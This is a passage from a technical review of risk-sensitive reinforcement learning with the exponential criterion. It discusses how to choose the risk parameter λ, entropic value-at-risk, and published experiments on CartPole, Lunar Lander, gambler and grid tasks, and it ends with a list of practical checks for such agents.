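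The last column shows why the advice to keep λ close to zero does not work for REINFORCE. As λ shrinks, the weight approaches 1/λ + R. The constant 1/λ has no effect on average, but it adds noise to every update, and at λ = −0.001 its magnitude is ten times the highest return. R-AC subtracts the critic's estimate, which removes most of this constant. This may be why R-AC worked at values of λ a hundred times smaller than those used with REINFORCE.

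Noorani and colleagues say that the exponential supplies a natural baseline, a quantity that an algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise. Strictly, only the constant term is a baseline, because the other terms depend on the return and change what the agent is optimising. But their results on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upwards, support the idea that noise matters. Ordinary REINFORCE failed to solve this task but succeeded with a conventional baseline, and the risk-sensitive versions did about as well as REINFORCE with that baseline or slightly better. A conventional baseline therefore provides part of the advantage over plain REINFORCE without any risk parameter.

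The published R-AC update has a misprint. It divides by |λ|, but the gradient of the criterion requires division by λ. Implementing the printed version with a negative λ would reverse the actor's learning and make successful actions less likely. The experiments presumably used the correct sign, since the risk-averse agents learned to balance the pole.

### Where the benefit ends

The gains were smaller on Acrobot. After training with a first link of length 1.0, the risk-averse R-AC agent was more robust than the risk-neutral one only when the length changed slightly. It is also unclear which values of λ were used, because the captions list −0.01 and 0.1 for the training curves but −0.001 and 0.005 for the robustness plots. The results therefore cannot support a recommendation for a specific value.

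The largest difference appeared in Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a rocket in wind. Noorani and colleagues trained at a wind strength of 5 and tested at 10 and 15. At λ = −0.01 the agent learned a near-optimal policy, with an average score around 200, which counts as solving the task. The risk-neutral agent did not learn a usable policy, and the agent with λ = 0.01 did better but still not well enough to be acceptable.

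This shows that a small negative λ can help an agent learn, but it is weak evidence about robustness, because the risk-neutral agent already failed in the wind it trained in and so could not get worse in stronger wind. A fairer test would compare the risk-averse agent with a risk-neutral agent trained for longer, or with a different algorithm, until it could land reliably at a wind strength of 5.

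Pooling test episodes across runs causes a similar difficulty. If one of ten training runs fails completely, its episodes make up a tenth of the total and can determine the worst-tenth average on their own. A higher average then means that training failed less often, which is valuable, but not that each finished policy is less risky. A user could avoid the failed run without using λ by training several agents and keeping the best. Reporting results separately for each run would distinguish the two effects.

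Noorani and colleagues also warn that large values of λ push the updates towards the limits of the computer's precision. They recommend the value closest to zero that still affects the agent's behaviour. They did not optimise λ, leaving its choice to later work. Their convergence result for REINFORCE applies only when λ is small enough, and how small depends on quantities a user would not know before training.

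### Comparing the studies on one scale

The magnitude of λ in these experiments ranges from 0.001 to 10, but the values are hard to compare without knowing the scale of the returns. CartPole allows a direct comparison because both studies used it with the same discount factor. The return in CartPole is at most 100, so the largest possible exponent is 100|λ|.

| Method in CartPole | Size of λ | Largest exponent | Result |
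| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network predicts exponentials (Granados and Pacheco) | 0.1 and 1 | 10 and 100 | optimal at one of four settings |
| Network predicts logarithms (Granados and Pacheco) | 0.1 and 1 | 10 and 100 | optimal at all four settings |
| REINFORCE, no critic (Noorani and colleagues) | 0.1 | 10 | faster learning, more robust |
| R-AC, critic predicts exponentials (Noorani and colleagues) | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 | more robust, especially for negative λ |

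The workable range of the risk parameter depends on what the network has to predict. A critic that predicted exponentials performed well when the largest exponent was at most 1 and became unreliable at 10 and above. Predicting logarithms, or using no critic, removed this restriction. Pereira Neto's results fit the same pattern. His networks predicted certainty equivalents, and the EEU version worked with λ = ±1.5 in a task where the safe route takes 27 steps, which gives an exponent of about 40.

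R-AC failed on the inverted pendulum when Granados and Pacheco ran it at λ = ±1, which is at least a hundred times the values its designers used for CartPole (see the table). The result confirms the designers' warning about large values, but it is not evidence against the method at the settings they recommend.

The advice to stay close to zero is compatible with the river crossing results, even though learned policies there varied most between runs near zero, because the studies measured different things. Pereira Neto recorded which policy each run learned, and near zero several policies had almost the same value. Noorani and colleagues recorded returns, which would look stable even if every run had learned a different policy of similar quality. This variation is a problem for users who need a specific attitude to risk rather than just a good controller.

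Neither study compares its policies on the larger tasks with an exact solution, so neither can show whether its agents have the risk attitude set by λ. An agent can earn good returns and rarely visit a noisy region even if its certainty equivalent is badly wrong. Neither study reports how such agents behave outside a simulator.

A small change to the robot tasks would test how closely agents follow the criterion. If the noisy side added a fixed bonus to the reward on every step, an agent that moves equally well in both directions should choose that side only when the bonus exceeds |λ|/2 times the variance of the noise. For Swimmer at λ = −0.01, it should switch at a bonus of 0.5 per step. An agent that switched at 0.1 would be behaving as if λ were −0.002, and the difference would measure how much clipping and the other approximations had weakened its risk aversion.

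## Choosing and checking the parameter

Testing whether a robot follows λ = −0.01 is useful only to someone who had a reason to choose that value. Most users find it easier to say how bad an outcome they could tolerate, and how often, than to choose λ. For negative λ, an inequality relates these tolerances to the certainty equivalent.

### From a tolerable outcome to λ

Let T be the lowest return that the user can tolerate. Because λ is negative, exp(λ × return) is at least exp(λT) whenever the return is T or less. The average of exp(λ × return) is therefore at least exp(λT) times the probability of such a return. Rearranging gives the Chernoff bound:

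P(return ≤ T) ≤ exp(−λT) × E[exp(λ × return)]

Write CE(λ) for the certainty equivalent. The expectation equals exp(λ × CE(λ)), so the right-hand side is exp(|λ| (T − CE(λ))). Setting this equal to a probability p and solving for T shows that, with probability at most p,

return ≤ CE(λ) + log(p)/|λ|

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so this limit lies below the certainty equivalent. The next table shows the limit at p = 0.01 for the repeated task, in which each try gives a reward of −1 and fails with probability 0.25.

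| λ | Certainty-equivalent cost | Added margin, log(1/p)/\|λ\| | Cost reached with probability at most 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1.36 | 46.05 | 47.4 |
| −0.5 | 1.49 | 9.21 | 10.7 |
| −1 | 1.85 | 4.61 | 6.46 |
| −1.2 | 2.24 | 3.84 | 6.07 |
| −1.38 | 4.47 | 3.34 | 7.80 |

The best guarantee, 6.07, comes from a λ of about −1.2. When λ is close to zero, the margin is so large that the guarantee is useless, and when λ is near the finiteness threshold, the certainty equivalent itself gets worse.

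Even this guarantee is loose. The agent needs seven or more tries in only 0.02 per cent of episodes, and four are enough in 99.6 per cent. No λ guarantees at most a 1 per cent chance of needing more than five tries, although the agent already meets that target.

The inequality also gives a first guess for λ. For negative λ, the certainty equivalent never exceeds the average return, so a guarantee at T requires |λ| to be at least log(1/p) divided by the distance from the average return to T. With an average return of −1.33 and T = −6.5, this minimum is 0.89. A rough estimate of the average return is enough to calculate this guess, and the result has the right units for the rewards. The guarantee depends on an accurate certainty equivalent, however, and will be too strong if the agent has missed a rare loss.

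### Entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is the best of these limits over all negative λ:

EVaR(p) = max over λ < 0 of [ CE(λ) + log(p)/|λ| ]

Strictly, it is a supremum, because the best λ can be infinite. In the repeated task, EVaR at p = 0.01 is −6.07. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies EVaR by 100 but doesn't change which policy is chosen, because the search finds a λ 100 times smaller. The search also avoids values of λ with no finite solution, because their limit is minus infinity.

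The user still has to choose p, and EVaR can be much stricter than one would expect from p. It never exceeds the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst share p of outcomes. That average never exceeds the value-at-risk, which is the return at the edge of that share. In the repeated task at p = 0.01, the three measures are −6.07, −4.52 and −4, in that order. For the gamble with a one-in-a-thousand loss of 10, at p = 0.05, they are −5.34, −0.2 and 0. The approximation is poor for this gamble because one rare outcome dominates the exponential. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, it should be better when rewards arrive often and in many sizes, which gives returns lighter tails.

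Familiar values such as 5 per cent can therefore produce extreme caution. In their planning paper, Su and colleagues computed EVaR policies for a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops after reaching a capital of 7 or going broke. At p = 0.2, the gambler quits at once, whatever the starting capital. At p = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 at a time and quits when only 1 is left. At p = 0.9, the gambler bets more and is more likely both to reach 7 and to go broke. The final capital changed accordingly over 7,000 simulated episodes.

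The river crossing is a more extreme case. Among the nine plans calculated earlier, without discounting, the bridge has the best EVaR for every p below about 0.85. A user who can accept a slow crossing one time in five would want a different plan, because the plan with five safe steps has an 84 per cent probability of reaching the goal in 19 steps, while the bridge takes 27.

### Learning an EVaR policy from samples

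Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, developed Q-learning algorithms for undiscounted tasks in which every policy eventually ends the episode. One takes a fixed negative λ and the other searches for the λ that maximises EVaR. Both start from a loss function for the temporal-difference error δ:

loss(δ) = (exp(λδ) − 1)/|λ| + δ

Ordinary Q-learning can use a squared error because the average minimises it. The certainty equivalent minimises this exponential loss in the same way, so an agent can approach it one sample at a time. Following the slope of the loss gives

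Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) − α [ exp(λδ) − 1 ]

For negative λ, this is the ETD update that Pereira Neto tested. It has the same enormous downward steps and the same slow recovery.

The algorithm adds a safeguard. If an error leaves a preset interval, the algorithm stops and returns minus infinity for the given λ, because the values are probably unbounded at that λ. The interval extends in both directions by the largest reward plus twice the largest plausible value, which the algorithm estimates from the average return and the range of returns.

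Su and colleagues warn that an interval that is too narrow can spoil a good solution, while one that is too wide delays the detection of divergence. For example, the true value in the repeated task at λ = −2 is minus infinity. If the estimated returns range from −10 to −1, the interval extends to about 44. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would fall far enough for divergence to be detected after about 530 updates. With a rate of 1/n at the n-th update, which the convergence theorem allows, detection would take around 10^20 updates.

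The printed heuristic for setting the interval adds up the rewards from all visits to a state-action pair instead of those from one episode, so the estimated range keeps growing with the amount of data. It also estimates the average return with a risk parameter printed as 1^−10, which equals 1. If the intended value is 10^−10, the ETD steps are so small that the estimate will barely change from zero. It would be better to calculate the average and the range from complete episodes.

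For EVaR, the algorithm replaces the continuous range of λ with a finite list. The margin log(1/p)/|λ| falls by δ*, the accuracy the user wants in the final EVaR, from each value to the next. The list starts at |λ| = 8δ*/(range of returns)², where the certainty equivalent is guaranteed to be within δ* of the average, and ends when the margin is at most δ*. With returns spread over 10 units and p = 0.05, an accuracy of 1 requires about 37 values of λ, and an accuracy of 0.1 requires about 3,700. Each value has its own Q-table, but every sample updates all the tables, so the search needs more memory and computation but no additional experience. The planning paper instead finds the starting value by halving |λ| until the certainty equivalent is close enough to the average. Without a model, this would require several training runs before the search could begin.

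The convergence theorem requires errors to stay inside the interval, in addition to the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates. Without discounting, an update does not necessarily shrink all errors by a fixed factor, so the proof relies on the weaker property that higher next-state values never lower the current value. The proof must separately assume that the estimates stay bounded.

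Small samples can make a gamble look better than it is, and searching over λ can make this error worse. If the agent tries the gamble 100 times without seeing its rare loss of 10, the estimated certainty equivalent is 0 at every λ. The search then selects the most negative λ on the list because the margin is smallest there. At p = 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.1, the estimated EVaR is about −0.1, while the true value is −5.34. The agent would therefore choose this gamble over a sure −1, even though the selected λ looks extremely cautious.

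### What the tabular tests found

Su and colleagues tested the algorithm on the gambler's problem and on a grid with a cliff. On the grid, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.91, earns 2 at the goal, and loses between 0.5 and 0.9 for stepping into the cliff region, which sends it back to a fixed cell. They compared the algorithm's EVaR with the exact value, computed by linear programming. The difference closed after about 20,000 samples on the grid at p = 0.3, and after about 30,000 on the gambler's problem at p = 0.4. Across six random seeds on the grid, the EVaR values had a standard deviation of 0.021. This is good evidence that the method can work in small tables, but they leave neural networks to later work.

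In the June 2025 version of their paper, Su and colleagues report a grid policy learned for p = 0.6 that cannot be optimal. They simulated the policies learned for p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 over 48,000 episodes each. The p = 0.2 policy had only positive returns, with an average of 1.92. The p = 0.6 policy had returns between −1 and 2, with an average of −0.074. They attribute the difference to risk aversion, but EVaR can never exceed the average return, so the p = 0.6 policy's EVaR is at most −0.074 at any p. The p = 0.2 policy's EVaR is at least 0 at any p because all its returns are positive, so it is the better policy even at p = 0.6.

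The second policy's arrows nearly all point up, away from the goal at the bottom of the grid, so the agent seems never to have learned to reach it. Slow learning may be the cause, because a larger p favours values of λ closer to zero, where ETD's effective learning rate is small. The simulation or the figure may also contain an error. The comparisons with the exact EVaR used p = 0.3 and 0.4, so they would not have revealed the problem.

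### Sweeping λ and choosing among the policies

Another approach is to compute the best policy for every λ in a range and let the user choose one. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* calls this set of policies the optimality front. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the front is finite, and each policy on it is optimal on one or more intervals of λ. In a randomly generated problem, when the best policy changes as λ varies, the old and new policies almost always differ in a single action, in one state at one time step.

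Evaluating a plain grid of λ values wastes most of the computation inside these intervals and can still miss a narrow one. At each λ it evaluates, the paper's algorithm, DOLFIN, measures the gap between the best action and the next best. It uses a theorem to convert that gap into a distance within which the best action cannot change, then jumps ahead by that distance. Near a switching point the distance shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm takes small fixed steps until the best action changes. DOLFIN works backwards from the last time step and stores the full distribution of returns, so evaluating many values of λ takes little computation.

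In the two-armed bandit, the jumps can be much smaller than necessary. If the risky arm's mean reward is 0.3 higher, the agent switches arms at λ = −1.28. The theorem allows a first jump from zero to −0.6, but the next jump is only 0.046. Even so, DOLFIN needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than an equally accurate grid in the paper's experiment.

That experiment modeled a shop that holds up to 10 items and orders stock over 10 periods with random demand. A single sweep found 20 policies. The planner then calculated each policy's probability of a very poor total profit and kept the one with the lowest.

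| Policy | Chance of earning at most 25% of the best average profit | Chance of earning at most 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-neutral | 0.0111% | 0.57% |
| λ chosen by the Chernoff bound | 0.0023% | 0.328% |
| Best policy in the sweep | 0.0013% | 0.326% |
| Best policy that may use the running total | 0.00006% | 0.079% |

Choosing the parameter directly from the sweep gave better results than choosing it by the bound, because the bound is loose. The last row shows that a planner that tracks the profit earned so far can do about 20 times better at the lower target than one using the exponential criterion, although the computation is much harder. In the paper's cliff task, where rewards are scarce, that gap can become insignificant.

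The same idea fixes the river example, where optimizing EVaR leads the agent to choose the bridge. The following table shows an original calculation for the nine plans, without discounting.

| λ | Best plan | Steps if the agent does not fall | Chance of taking longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to −0.03 | 5 safe steps | 19 | 16% |
| −0.03 to −0.08 | 6 safe steps | 21 | 8% |
| −0.08 to −0.11 | 7 safe steps | 23 | 4% |
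| below −0.11 | bridge | 27 | 0% |

A user who accepts a 20 per cent chance of a slow trip would choose the first plan, and the others suit tolerances of 10, 5 and 1 per cent. The choice of plan changes only when the parameter is between 0 and −0.11. A grid with a spacing of 0.1, like Pereira Neto's, would miss the plan with six safe steps.

DOLFIN needs known probabilities, and the paper leaves learning from samples to later research. Without a model, a user can train agents at several values of λ and compare the results. The comparison must use a measure that doesn't depend on λ, such as a quantile of the return or the share of episodes that reach the goal. Distinguishing a 4 per cent chance of a fall from an 8 per cent chance with reasonable reliability takes about 500 test episodes per policy, on top of the training runs.

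### Changing λ during training

A schedule starts with λ near zero and moves it gradually to its final value. The update rules suggest that this would help with the exponential criterion, though they are weaker evidence than a training experiment. For negative λ, an agent that begins with risk-neutral values mostly has to lower its estimates as λ falls, and both EEU and ETD lower estimates quickly. The agent also gathers experience of risky actions before it starts to avoid them. A schedule does not change the fixed point for the final λ, so it cannot help if that λ is a poor choice or has no finite solution. An ETD agent would also need a larger α early on, because its effective learning rate shrinks as |λ| approaches zero.

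An adaptive method could adjust λ while the agent learns, always moving towards a better EVaR limit. For a fixed policy this search is easy, because the limit is a concave function of 1/λ and any local optimum is also the global one. When the policy changes with λ, there can be local optima that are worse than the global one. Suppose the agent in the repeated task can also take a sure route at a cost of 6.5, and p is 0.01. Retrying at λ = −1.2 gives a limit of 6.07. An agent that starts at λ = −2 takes the sure route, and its limit then improves from 8.8 towards 6.5 as λ becomes more negative. The method would therefore keep moving λ away from −1.2 and never find that retrying is better.

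A policy conditioned on λ takes the parameter as an input, so the user can change it after training. Su and colleagues use a simple version, training a separate Q-table for each λ side by side on shared experience. A neural network could also share its weights across values of λ. Certainty equivalents vary smoothly with λ, which should help the network interpolate. Small errors would still shift the switching points, and in the river, all the switching points on the risk-averse side lie within 0.11 of zero.

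### Learning the distribution first

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full probability distribution of each action's return, so the agent can apply a risk preference to that distribution when it chooses an action. Théate and Ernst (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, ranked actions by an equally weighted sum of the average return and the 10 per cent quantile of the return. Their results are only indirect evidence about λ, because this preference contains no exponential.

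They compared their agent with an ordinary deep Q-network on three 3 × 3 grids. In one grid, the agent chooses between two equally distant goals. One is worth about 0.3, and the other is worth about 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. The ordinary network chose the gamble, and the risk-sensitive agent chose the safer goal. The risk-sensitive agent's average return was 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary network, but its 10 per cent quantile was −0.126, compared with −1.246. In another grid, with a possible trap on the shortest path and random wind, the risk-sensitive agent's average was only slightly lower, at 0.333 compared with 0.347, and its quantile was 0.018 compared with −1.03. If we ignore discounting and the small noise in the rewards, an agent with the exponential criterion would also prefer the safer goal in the first grid for λ below about −0.47.

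Learning is only partly separate from the risk preference. The training target for each action uses the next action that the risk preference selects, so the learned distribution describes the returns of that particular risk-sensitive policy. A user who later changes the weights can re-rank the current actions, but the distributions still assume that the agent follows the old policy after that action. The agent has to learn again to make the distributions consistent with the new weights. Théate and Ernst give no convergence guarantee and describe the three tasks as toy problems.

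For the exponential criterion, learning the return distribution avoids having to handle exponentiated returns during training. The agent can then use log-sum-exp to compute the certainty equivalent at any λ from the learned distribution. However, the result is still sensitive to errors in the probabilities of rare outcomes. If the network gives the one-in-a-thousand loss of 10 half its true probability, the certainty equivalent at λ = −1 is −2.49 instead of −3.14. If the network represents the distribution by 200 equally likely values, the smallest nonzero probability it can represent is 0.005, so the loss may be missing altogether.

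### A sequence of checks

No method of choosing λ guarantees that an agent will learn the corresponding policy. The table lists six checks, starting with those that need no training. Researchers have used some of the six in experiments, and others are inferences from the theory and the update rules.

| Check | Failure it can reveal | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Test whether the value is finite | No solution at this λ | Proof by Su and colleagues |
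| 2. Rescale the rewards and λ together | Numerical trouble, or settings tied to one reward scale | Inferred |
| 3. Solve a small version exactly | A biased or slow learner | Used by Pereira Neto and by Su and colleagues |
| 4. Repeat over random seeds | Policies that depend on luck | Used by both |
| 5. Record the largest exponent | Overflow, and estimates that rest on a few samples | First part used by Pereira Neto, second part inferred |
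| 6. Examine all returns in fresh episodes | A wrong choice of λ, missed losses, goals never reached | Simulation used by Su and colleagues, tail comparison inferred |

When the transition probabilities are known, the spectral radius determines whether a given policy's risk-sensitive value is finite. When they are estimates, the test should allow for their uncertainty. If an agent has observed a failure rate of 25 per cent in 300 tries, the true rate could plausibly be 30 per cent, which lowers the threshold for |λ| in the repeated task from 1.39 to 1.20. Setting λ = −1.3 would then be unsafe, although it passes the test at the estimated rate.

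To test rescaling, the user multiplies the rewards and starting estimates by 10 and divides λ by 10. With ETD, the user also multiplies the learning rate by 10. A tabular agent with the same random seed should then make the same choices, apart from differences caused by rounding. With a neural network, the optimiser may respond to the new scale, so the comparison should cover several seeds. If the policies change, something besides λ is also affecting the agent's behaviour.

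A learner can be checked against an exact solution of a small version of the task. The exact calculation has to use the learner's criterion, including its treatment of discounting, and the small version should keep the penalties and rare events of the full task. A smaller grid shortens the episodes and so shrinks the exponents, so a learner can pass the check there and still overflow on the full grid. If the exact policy is itself unacceptable, the user needs a different λ or criterion.

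Comparisons across random seeds should cover the policies as well as their average returns. If six runs all produce the same policy, up to 39 per cent of further runs could still produce a different one, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 runs that all produce the same policy.

**The largest exponent.** Logging the exponent is safer than logging its exponential, which may already have overflowed. The exponent is λ times the estimate or target in EEU, and λ times the error in ETD. It is also useful to log the share of the summed exponentials that comes from the largest term. In a thousand tries of the rare-loss gamble at λ = −1, a single loss accounts for 96 per cent of the sum, so the estimate effectively depends on one observation, even if the arithmetic is exact.

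The final test should run without exploration or learning, on episodes that were not used to choose λ. It should report how often the agent reaches the goal and the full range of returns, including the worst. The test needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one one-in-a-thousand loss.

These episodes can also show that a certainty equivalent is too high. Suppose an agent at λ = −1 has missed the loss of 10 and values the gamble at 0. The Chernoff bound then implies that a return of −10 should occur at most once in 22,000 episodes on average. Three such losses in 3,000 episodes would be strong evidence that the agent's estimate is wrong.
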